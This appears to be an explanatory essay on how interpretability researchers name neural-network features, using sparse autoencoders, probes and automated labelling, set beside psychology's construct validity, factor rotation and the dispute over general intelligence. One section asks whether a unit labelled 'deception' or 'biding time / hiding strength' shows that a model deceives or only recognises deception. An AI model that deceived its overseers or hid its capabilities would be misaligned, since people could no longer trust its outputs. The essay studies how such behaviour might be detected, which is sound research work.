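# Naming the internal features of neural networks by what they correlate with

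## What is a feature of a neural network, and how does it get its name?

A feature of a neural network is a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, that researchers treat as carrying one meaning. They name it after the inputs that activate it and the outputs that accompany it in a trained network, using labels such as "Arabic script", "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations by which networks arrive at their outputs. The field exists because nobody writes those computations by hand. Developers design a training process that sets the network's internal numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do.

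Naming a feature "deception" may mean only that a part of the network becomes active on texts about lying, or it may mean that the network uses that part to deceive. Psychologists face the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly and which they infer from test scores and behaviour. The meaning that researchers can justify for a feature's name depends first on how they find features and choose names for them.

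### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text. A neuron is one position in such a list. When the number at that position is well above zero for some input, researchers say that the neuron fires on that input.

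The list is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space assigns a weight to each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. A single neuron is the direction with one weight set to 1 and the rest to 0. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for layers whose design singles out the individual positions in the list, typically because a non-linear function acts on each number separately. The residual stream, a running total to which the layers of a language model add their results, has no such positions, so researchers have to look for directions there from the start.

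### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Image networks contain neurons that fire on curves and little else. Neurons this specific seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. No short label fits such neurons, which are called polysemantic.

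The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. If features with directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap.

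*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue each have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, the reading along red is 1 and the readings along green and blue are −½. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes these false readings. If red and green are present together, their readings are each ½ instead of 1. If all three colours are present, they cancel, and the activation is the same as for no colour. The scheme works only while few features are present at once, a condition researchers call sparsity.

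Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large networks can store far more features, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

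These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the network predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two unrelated meanings, although no directions overlap.

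Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature that is independent of the methods for finding one. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property of the input that humans can understand, and any property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They use the third, though they admit it is slightly circular.

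### Sparse autoencoders, probes and concept vectors

If features are overlapping directions, somebody has to recover the directions from the activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. Let $x$ be one activation, a list of $D$ numbers. The SAE's encoder turns it into $F$ new numbers, with $F$ usually much larger than $D$:

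$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, F$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Each $f_i(x)$ says how active one SAE unit is. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from these numbers:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to unit $i$, $c$ is a constant offset, and the list of all the $d_i$ is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions so as to make a loss small. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one:

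$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|_2 \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many activations. The reconstruction term, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, so it is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The sparsity term penalizes each active unit in proportion to how much it contributes, which favors using few units per activation. Without this term, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of units, but if it were the only term, the SAE would do best by switching every unit off. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The sparsity term includes the length $\|d_i\|_2$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and stretching $d_i$ to match.

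Neither term rewards a unit for matching a human concept or measures the unit's effect on the network's output. Any recognisable meaning a unit has is a by-product of compression.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the units never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Many papers call SAE units "features" or "latents", though "latent" has a different meaning in psychology. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks really consist of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

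Probing starts with a concept that the researcher has already chosen. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the researcher collects inputs, labels each one by whether the concept is present, records the network's activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights form a direction, which is named after the concept. Probing finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for and could define well enough to label examples. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

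Researchers can compute a concept vector without a classifier. In the simplest case, they subtract one activation from another. Elhage and colleagues mention the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", which gives a gender direction. With more texts, researchers average the activations over those that have a property and subtract the average over those that lack it, $v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$. They name the direction after this property, but the two groups of texts may differ in other ways too. If the deceptive texts in a collection are also angrier than the honest ones, the direction labelled "deception" contains some anger as well.

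### How a unit gets its label

Researchers name a probe or a concept vector before they find its direction, whereas an SAE unit has only a number until someone names it. One example is unit 3450 in one of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons.

The researchers run text through the network and the SAE, record the unit's activation at every token, and sort the passages by activation strength. The passages that activate unit 3450 most strongly are in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script, so a person who reads them labels the unit "Arabic script". There can be millions of units, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model often writes the label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show the model 32-token excerpts in which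 they emphasise the tokens that activate the unit and include the strength of each activation. Labels written from the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss the weaker activations, while labels written from the whole range can be too broad to be informative.

A label at this stage is a guess about passages that nobody has looked at yet, so the next step is to score it on some of them. A computer can do this directly for Arabic script, which has its own character codes. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which unit 3450 is active. That share rises from 25% where the unit is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The unit also misses some Arabic. In random examples it is inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different unit activates. Bricken and colleagues say they picked such cases because they are easy to check. Most labels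 can't be checked by character code, so a language model has to judge from the label alone which new passages should activate the unit.

A unit's name can also describe its effect on the network's output. A unit may be called "bridge" because it activates on passages about bridges, or because it raises the score of the word "bridge" as the next token. To find an output-based name, researchers compute the dot product $e_w \cdot d_i$ of the unit's direction $d_i$ and the vector $e_w$ that the network uses to score each word $w$, then list the words with the largest products. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single unit in both ways. A passage that activates it strongly is about cooking starch in pits and ovens, and the words whose scores it raises include "food", "Foods" and "consumer".

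In that case, the description of the inputs that activate the unit agrees with the description of its effect on the output. The two can differ, because a language model processes the current text in stages to predict the next word, and a unit may be involved at any stage. Paulo and colleagues found a unit in Google's model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but they could not give a simple description of the inputs that activate it. An input description would be something like "places where a word about reputation is likely to come next", which restates the output.

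### A short history

The practice is older than SAEs. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI reported that a single neuron in a network trained on product reviews tracked whether a review was favourable. In the same year, a method called Network Dissection labelled the units of image networks by comparing the parts of a picture where each unit fired with outlines people had drawn around objects and materials. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write and score a label for every neuron in GPT-2, an older model. OpenAI, which published the work, called the labels imperfect. Bricken and colleagues published a large dictionary of features in October 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) pursued the same idea in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Templeton and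 colleagues applied the method to a commercial model in 2024.

### Three claims in one name

On the modest reading, labelling an SAE unit "deception" just means that the unit fires on deception. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives a strict version of this claim, in which the unit fires on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept. Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as deception. A definition of fraud, a liar in a novel, a user lying to the model and the model itself writing a falsehood are different things, and a unit may fire on one but not the others. The unit must also not fire on related concepts such as secrecy, fiction and honest error. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. They list a unit labelled "biding time / hiding strength" among those related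 to deception and power-seeking, and the passages that activate it most include lines in which characters wait for their revenge.

The causal claim is that changing the unit changes the output in the way the name implies. Researchers test it by ablation, which removes the unit's contribution, or by steering, which adds to its activation or fixes it at a chosen value. For the name "deception" to be right in this sense, increasing the unit's activation should make the model deceive more, and decreasing it should make the model deceive less. It would not be enough for the model to talk about deception more or to produce garbled text that happens to contain falsehoods.

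The mechanistic claim is that, when nobody intervenes, the network computes at this unit whether deception is occurring, or whether to deceive, and later layers use the result as the answer. For the claim to be true, the unit's inputs and the later computations that use its output must fit this description in ordinary runs where the model deceives. Sharkey and colleagues expect that it may be hard to tell features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it.

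Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, likewise distinguish whether a feature predicts sentiment, can be used to steer it, or mediates the model's own decision about it, and say that each claim needs its own test. None of the three guarantees the next. A unit can fire on every lie in a collection even if no later layer uses its output. Forcing a unit to a high value can make a model lie even if the unit plays no part when the model lies unprompted. Ablating a unit that the network does use for deceiving may have no visible effect, because another part of the network carries the same information and compensates.

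## How does psychology establish things it cannot observe?

Psychologists infer a person's anxiety from answers to a questionnaire, ratings by friends or sweating palms. By the 1940s they had many terms for things they inferred this way, such as drive, habit strength and libido, and they disagreed about what a psychologist claims by using such a term.

### Summaries of observations and things that exist

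MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) sorted psychology's theoretical terms into two kinds. An intervening variable only summarises relations between observable quantities. A hypothetical construct refers to a supposed entity or process that nobody has observed and that has further effects of its own. In their examples from physics, the resistance of a wire is an intervening variable, because stating it amounts to stating how many amperes flow at a given number of volts. The electron is a hypothetical construct. Physicists infer electrons from observations, but a statement about electrons means more than the observations that support it.

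Habit strength is a less obvious case. Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist of the time, defined the strength $H$ of a habit by an equation:

$$H = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\;e^{-jt}\;e^{-ut'}\,(1-e^{-iN})$$

Here $N$ is the number of rewards an animal has received for a response, $w$ is the size of the reward, $t$ is the delay before it arrives, and $t'$ is the time between the signal and the response. Researchers fit the remaining constants on the right to the data. The experimenter sets or counts all four variables, so asking whether habit strength exists is the same as asking whether responses depend on them in this way. A theorist could just as well name the last term, or the product of the first two. MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables that a theorist could define from this equation. They all lead to the same predictions, so the only reason to prefer one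 is convenience.

If "habit strength" also refers to something in the animal's nerves, the equation could fit every experiment even if the claim about the nerves were false. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this added content "surplus meaning". Physicists can start from the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny moving particles and derive the law that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature. They can't derive the particles from the law, because the law might hold for some other reason.

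MacCorquodale and Meehl criticise theorists who introduce a term as a general name and later use it, without saying so, for an unobserved entity with causal powers. A psychoanalyst may introduce libido as a general name for sexual needs, which assumes little. Later, the psychoanalyst explains symptoms by saying that libido flows, builds up behind obstacles and turns into anxiety, although anatomists know of nothing in the nervous system that behaves like fluid in a pipe. MacCorquodale and Meehl do not object to positing unobserved entities, but they ask theorists to state openly what properties an entity has, and to posit none that conflicts with findings in neighbouring sciences.

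In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman had proposed a stricter view, operationism, which holds that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, quote his conclusion that two sets of operations make two concepts, which strictly need two names. "Intelligence" would then mean a score on one particular test, and a score on a different test would be a different concept. Under operationism, a term that summarizes measurements can't come to name an underlying entity, because the term has no content beyond its procedure.

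If a concept is defined by the procedure that measures it, no one can ask whether the procedure measures it well. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of hunger, which an operationist might define as the time since an animal last ate. Anyone who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will reject this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. They also describe how people first judged temperature by touch and later measured it with a mercury column. The column's height agreed roughly with touch but gave more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. The theory of moving molecules eventually explained why it worked, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. An operationist cannot call the thermometer an improvement on touch, because under operationism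 the two measure different concepts.

### The network around anxiety

Cronbach and Meehl use "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists infer from observations and for which no single observation is the final standard. They argue that saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the whole system of laws a nomological network. Its laws connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, and constructs with each other. A construct is admissible only if at least some of the laws in its network involve observable quantities.

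Suppose psychologists want to claim that a questionnaire, test X, measures how prone people are to anxiety. Their theory of anxiety should then lead them to expect results like the following correlations, which Cronbach and Meehl made up. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other with a straight line.

- High scorers' palms sweat more when someone tells them that they have failed an exam (0.50).
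- Members of their fraternity rate high scorers as tense (0.45).
- Painful electric shocks disrupt high scorers' thinking more (0.55).
- High scorers also score high on an existing anxiety questionnaire (0.68).
- Average scores are highest in patients with an anxiety state, lower in patients with reactive depression, lower again in people without a diagnosis, and lowest in people with a psychopathic personality.
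- Scores have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values.

The first result could have another explanation. Students who care a great deal about grades may also sweat when they hear they have failed, so test X might measure academic ambition. If it did, its scores would be expected to correlate with career aims and social class. The near-zero correlations in the last item make that explanation unlikely, and the electric shocks have nothing to do with grades. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to many predictions about similar ones, because a rival explanation that covers them all is harder to find.

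Suppose the first prediction fails, and high scorers sweat no more than low scorers. Test X may not measure anxiety but something else, such as how willing people are to admit to worries. The theory could also be wrong, and only some kinds of anxiety make people sweat. Or the experiment may have been a poor test, perhaps because the students did not believe the news about their exam. This one result cannot show researchers which explanation is right. They will tend to blame the test if the theory has a long record of success, and the theory if the test has the longer record. Cronbach and Meehl think that most cases in psychology fall between these two. They add that a researcher who saves the theory by dividing anxiety into two types has redefined the construct and must gather new data to check the new version.

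Without that rule a psychologist could explain away any result. Even with it, the networks of the 1950s were loose. Cronbach and Meehl admit that nobody yet knows precisely what anxiety is, because nobody knows all the laws involving it. One of their examples is the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Its developers based the scale on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores later turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible, and professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl count these findings in the scale's favour, because clinicians who know it would have guessed all of them. They also doubt that any short description of behaviour could cover both the hunters and the actors. The guesses are good evidence if the clinicians made them before seeing the scores, but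 outsiders cannot check a theory that exists mainly in the heads of experienced clinicians.

Psychologists have been quicker to adopt the term "construct validity" than to do the work it requires. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify validity and concludes that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

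### Two traits, two methods

Before psychologists can test a theory about anxiety, they need some confidence in their measures of it. Campbell and Fiske proposed a check that requires little theory and starts by distinguishing reliability from convergent validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, as when people take the same questionnaire twice. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same thing, such as a questionnaire and the judgement of friends. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable, and its error shows up only when you compare it with a different scale.

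A measure must also distinguish its target from similar things, which is called discriminant validity. The classic failure is a test of "social intelligence" that Robert Thorndike studied in 1936. It had subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary, all with social content, and Thorndike compared them with similar subtests of mental alertness. In the figures that Campbell and Fiske reprint, the three social subtests correlate with one another at 0.28 on average, and with alertness subtests of a different type at 0.33. The people who named the test had assumed a separate social ability, but these correlations provide no evidence of one.

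Researchers check for convergent and discriminant validity together by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske call the table a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The made-up example below has two traits, anxiety and anger, and two methods, a questionnaire and ratings by friends. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Anger, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends | Anger, friends |
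|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.88) | | | |
| Anger, questionnaire | 0.30 | (0.86) | | |
| Anxiety, friends | 0.58 | 0.20 | (0.84) | |
| Anger, friends | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.34 | (0.82) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods must correlate well above zero. Here they correlate at 0.58 for anxiety and 0.55 for anger.
2. These values must be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, here 0.20 and 0.18.
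3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.30 and 0.34.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. Testing this takes at least three traits. If anxiety is closer to anger than to shyness on the questionnaire, it should also be closer to anger in the friends' ratings.

Meeting the first condition is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. The invented numbers meet all the conditions that two traits allow one to test. Real ones rarely did. In a study of schoolchildren from 1934, one method was ratings by classmates and the other was a word-association test. These are the correlations for courtesy and honesty:

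| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Courtesy as rated by classmates has almost no relation to courtesy on the word test. The correlation is 0.13, lower than the 0.14 between *honesty* as rated by classmates and courtesy on the word test. This is partly because the word test is so unreliable. But even with reliabilities of 0.82 for the ratings and 0.28 for the test, the correlation could reach $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.28} \approx 0.48$ if both methods measured exactly the same courtesy, and the observed value is far lower. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings would miss this disagreement and might conclude from the 0.74 correlation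 between courtesy and honesty that courteous children are also honest.

Classmates who like a child probably rate the child highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose the trait accounts for 20% of the variance in each rating (its spread across children), the rater's liking of the child for 60%, and noise for the rest. Courtesy and honesty ratings will correlate at 0.6 even if the two traits are unrelated, because both ratings reflect the same liking. If a second method also gets 20% of its variance from the trait but is unaffected by liking, the two measures of courtesy will correlate at only 0.2.

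An effect of this kind can be mistaken for confirmation of a theory. In a study that Campbell had published with a colleague in 1957, people's attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64 when interviewers assessed both, which on its own looks like good evidence for a general attitude towards authority. When the same people described their fathers and bosses by ticking traits on a list, the correlation was 0.23. The interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated at −0.10, so there was little reason to believe that either method measured that attitude.

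According to Campbell and Fiske, two methods may disagree because neither measures the trait, because only one does, or because there is no single trait to measure. Methods that agree may still share a fault. One of their examples tests knowledge of mechanical facts and of electrical facts, each with verbal and with pictorial questions. By one rough estimate, 61% of the reliable variance came from something that all four measures had in common. This could be practical knowledge from working in industry or, since all four were multiple-choice, skill at taking such tests. Campbell and Fiske consider the common part uninterpretable until someone adds more distinct methods and traits. Discriminant validity also has no natural end point, because researchers can distinguish a trait only from the other traits they have thought to measure.

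### Factors and their rotation

Psychologists usually analyse what several measures have in common with a factor model. In this model, each observed score is a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities, the factors, plus an error:

$$x_i = \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the person's values on two factors. The weights $\lambda_{i1}$ and $\lambda_{i2}$, called loadings, say how much each factor contributes to the test, and $e_i$ covers everything peculiar to the test, including measurement error. The factors are latent variables, unobserved quantities that a statistical model posits to explain correlations among observed scores. If all scores and factors have a variance of 1, and the factors and errors are uncorrelated, the model predicts this correlation between tests $i$ and $j$:

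$$r_{ij} = \lambda_{i1}\lambda_{j1} + \lambda_{i2}\lambda_{j2}$$

Researchers look for loadings that make the predicted correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. Suppose that vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.52, that jigsaw puzzles and map reading also correlate at 0.52, and that every other pair of these four tests correlates at 0.20. Two psychologists might describe the results like this:

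| Test | First psychologist: general ability | First psychologist: words over shapes | Second psychologist: verbal ability | Second psychologist: spatial ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Reading | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Map reading | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The first psychologist's loadings predict a correlation of $0.60 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.52$ between vocabulary and reading, and $0.60 \times 0.60 - 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.20$ between vocabulary and jigsaw puzzles. The second psychologist's loadings predict the same correlations: $0.71^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.52$ and $2 \times 0.71 \times 0.14 \approx 0.20$. Both descriptions fit perfectly, although only one includes a general ability.

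The reason is geometrical. If one plots each test as a point, with its two loadings as coordinates, the predicted correlations depend only on how far the points are from the origin and on the angles between them. The second psychologist has left the points where they were and turned the axes by 45 degrees, reversing the direction of one. For vocabulary, the new loadings are $(0.60+0.40)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ and $(0.60-0.40)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$. Any other angle would do as well. In matrix form, if $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings and $R$ is a rotation, so that $RR^\top = I$, then

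$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^\top = \Lambda R R^\top \Lambda^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top$$

and the predicted correlations stay the same. With two or more factors, then, the correlations alone do not identify the loadings, meaning that they do not fix them to one value. Testing more people doesn't help, because the two psychologists would still agree on every correlation.

Hull could likewise group the terms of his equation in many ways without changing a prediction. Psychologists commonly choose a rotation in which each test has a high loading on as few factors as possible, which here favours the second psychologist. This is a preference for simple descriptions, and anyone who claims that minds are built that way needs a further argument. Cronbach and Meehl accept factors as a convenient frame of reference, to be judged by how many inferences they support. Researchers who call them "real dimensions"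 of personality have a heavy burden of proof.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that psychologists can interpret latent variable models consistently only if they take the latent variables to exist, rather than treating them as a convenient frame of reference. They allow that a latent variable may cause the scores, but the causal claim has to match the kind of model. A model of differences between people may support the claim that differences in anxiety cause differences in scores, but it doesn't establish that one person's score would rise if that person became more anxious. To claim that, researchers have to model what happens within individuals.

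### Naming a factor, and the dispute over general intelligence

After choosing a rotation, researchers look at which tests load highly on a factor and name it after what those tests seem to have in common. The name has no effect on the loadings. In 1983 the psychologist Norman Cliff warned against what is now called the naming fallacy, the belief that one understands a factor because one has named it.

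Cronbach and Meehl had described how such a name can go wrong. A researcher gives people seven tests that might have to do with intelligence. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities share a large factor, while reaction time, sensitivity of touch and dividing a line in half do not. The researcher decides that intelligence is the "manipulation of words". This fits further findings that people with low scores also struggle to express their ideas and misread complicated instructions. Then a test in which people arrange blocks, with instructions given in mime, also loads highly on the factor. Arranging blocks is not a manipulation of words, so the researcher has to reinterpret the factor again.

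Intelligence is also the subject of the longest dispute about whether a factor is real. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he explained this by a general intelligence, $g$, that contributes to them all. With a single factor, rotation is no longer a problem, because there is only one axis. The predicted correlation between two tests is $r_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$, so for any four tests

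$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

since each product equals $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. Spearman and his followers found patterns close to this in real test scores and took them as evidence for $g$.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate as if they shared a general factor when they don't. He made up scores from throws of dice, with groups of tests sharing some throws but no throw counting towards every test. A small example uses six dice and four "tests", each the sum of three dice: test A uses dice 1, 2 and 3, test B uses 1, 4 and 5, test C uses 2, 4 and 6, and test D uses 3, 5 and 6. Any two tests share one die, so every correlation is ⅓. A model with one general factor and loadings of $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ fits these correlations perfectly, even though each die affects only two tests.

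Thomson later developed this into a theory of the mind, in which each test draws on a random sample of many small, independent elements. If test $i$ draws on a fraction $p_i$ of them, two tests should correlate at about $\sqrt{p_i}\sqrt{p_j}$. This has the same form as Spearman's $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, with $\lambda_i = \sqrt{p_i}$, so the loading that Spearman interpreted as a test's dependence on $g$ would measure how many elements the test uses.

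Thomson's argument doesn't refute general intelligence. Both theories can explain why mental tests almost always correlate positively and why the scores help to predict success at school and work, though Thomson's requires that schoolwork and jobs also draw on many of the elements. The theories differ over what an intervention should do. In the dice example, raising die 1 improves only tests A and B, whereas raising a true general ability would improve all four tests. As a summary of positive correlations, $g$ is an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense and is hard to object to. Showing that $g$ is a single cause requires evidence other than the correlations.

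Borsboom (2006) notes that researchers in most areas of psychology, including personality and intelligence, rarely attempt serious statistical modelling of their measurements. Many therefore never reach questions about rotation or rival causes.

### Does validity belong to the interpretation or to the test?

Later theorists disagreed about what "valid" applies to. Samuel Messick, in 1989, and Michael Kane, from 1992 on, applied it to interpretations and uses of scores. Kane asks test users to set out the steps from a person's answers to a decision, with separate evidence for each step. They might go from the answers to a score, then to how the person would do on similar questions, then to performance outside the test, and finally to admitting the person to a course.

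On this view, a test can serve one purpose and fail another. Suppose many pupils lose points on a mathematics test made up of word problems because they misread the questions. Their low scores may be good evidence that they will struggle in a course whose textbook also uses word problems, but poor evidence that they are bad at mathematics. It therefore makes little sense to call the test itself valid or invalid. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", and the 1999 edition of the American testing standards takes a position similar to Messick's and Kane's.

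Borsboom, Cramer and Kievit object that Messick and Kane's view, which treats validity as the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, makes validity depend too much on the state of the evidence. In the 17th century, chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. On this view, interpreting a measurement as an amount of phlogiston was valid while the evidence seemed good and became invalid when the theory collapsed. Borsboom and colleagues find this absurd, because there was never any phlogiston to measure. They add that even an interpretation on which a test measures nothing could have high construct validity, if the evidence supported it. A defender of Messick and Kane can answer that the chemists' belief was justified but false, and that people can act only on the evidence they have. But we would then need a separate word for whether a test measures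 what people think it measures.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. This definition separates measuring from predicting. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow. Shoe size can therefore predict vocabulary, but it doesn't measure it, because a larger vocabulary doesn't make feet bigger. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers validating a test should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how the attribute correlates with other attributes.

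These conditions are hard to check for the attributes that psychologists care about most. Nobody has settled whether general intelligence exists as a single cause, so on this definition nobody knows whether any test of it is valid. Schools and employers have to make decisions in the meantime. Borsboom and colleagues can reply that not knowing whether a test is valid doesn't change what validity is.

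In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2020) doubts that any causal account can make validity independent of the context in which people use a test, though some supporters of such accounts believe they do. If everyone in a class reads well, differences in scores on the mathematics test come mostly from differences in mathematical skill, but if many pupils are still learning the language, they come largely from differences in reading. Mathematical skill exists and affects the scores in both classes, so someone who wants to call the test a valid measure of it in only one of them has to say how much of the variation the skill must cause, and among whom.

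## Does the label predict when the feature fires?

A unit labeled "references to coffee" should fire on passages about coffee and on nothing else. Researchers test the label by having a language model use it to predict which passages activate the unit, without access to the unit's activations. They then compare the predictions with what the unit does. These tests measure only how well the label describes when the unit fires, because researchers don't change the unit or trace its effect on later layers.

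### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI scored its labels for GPT-2's neurons by simulation, in which the judge guesses how active the unit is at every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the guessed and actual activations. Guessing token by token is slow, so researchers use only a few passages per unit, usually a mix of random ones and those that activate the unit most strongly. Paulo and colleagues point out that including so many strong passages makes a small sample less noisy but also biases it.

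In detection, the judge predicts only which passages activate the unit. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described one version in July 2024. For each unit, the group took 50 passages on which the unit fires, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 20 random passages on which it doesn't. The judge saw five passages at a time. If the label is about the tight end, a position in American football, the judge should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. EleutherAI estimated that simulation cost nearly 40 times as much as detection.

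In fuzzing, every passage activates the unit. Some passages have marks around the words on which the unit fires, and others have marks around randomly chosen words. The judge has to say whether the right words are marked. Given the football label, the judge should accept marks around "tight end" and reject marks around "about".

EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The narrow label scores lower in detection if the test includes enough passages with "won't stop". The broad label can do well in both simulation and detection, because a handful of random passages will rarely contain "stop" in other contexts. Detection also doesn't test where in the passage the unit fires, so a label that names only the general topic may pass. Fuzzing can expose that mistake,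 but it uses only passages on which the unit fires, so it can't measure how many other passages the label fits.

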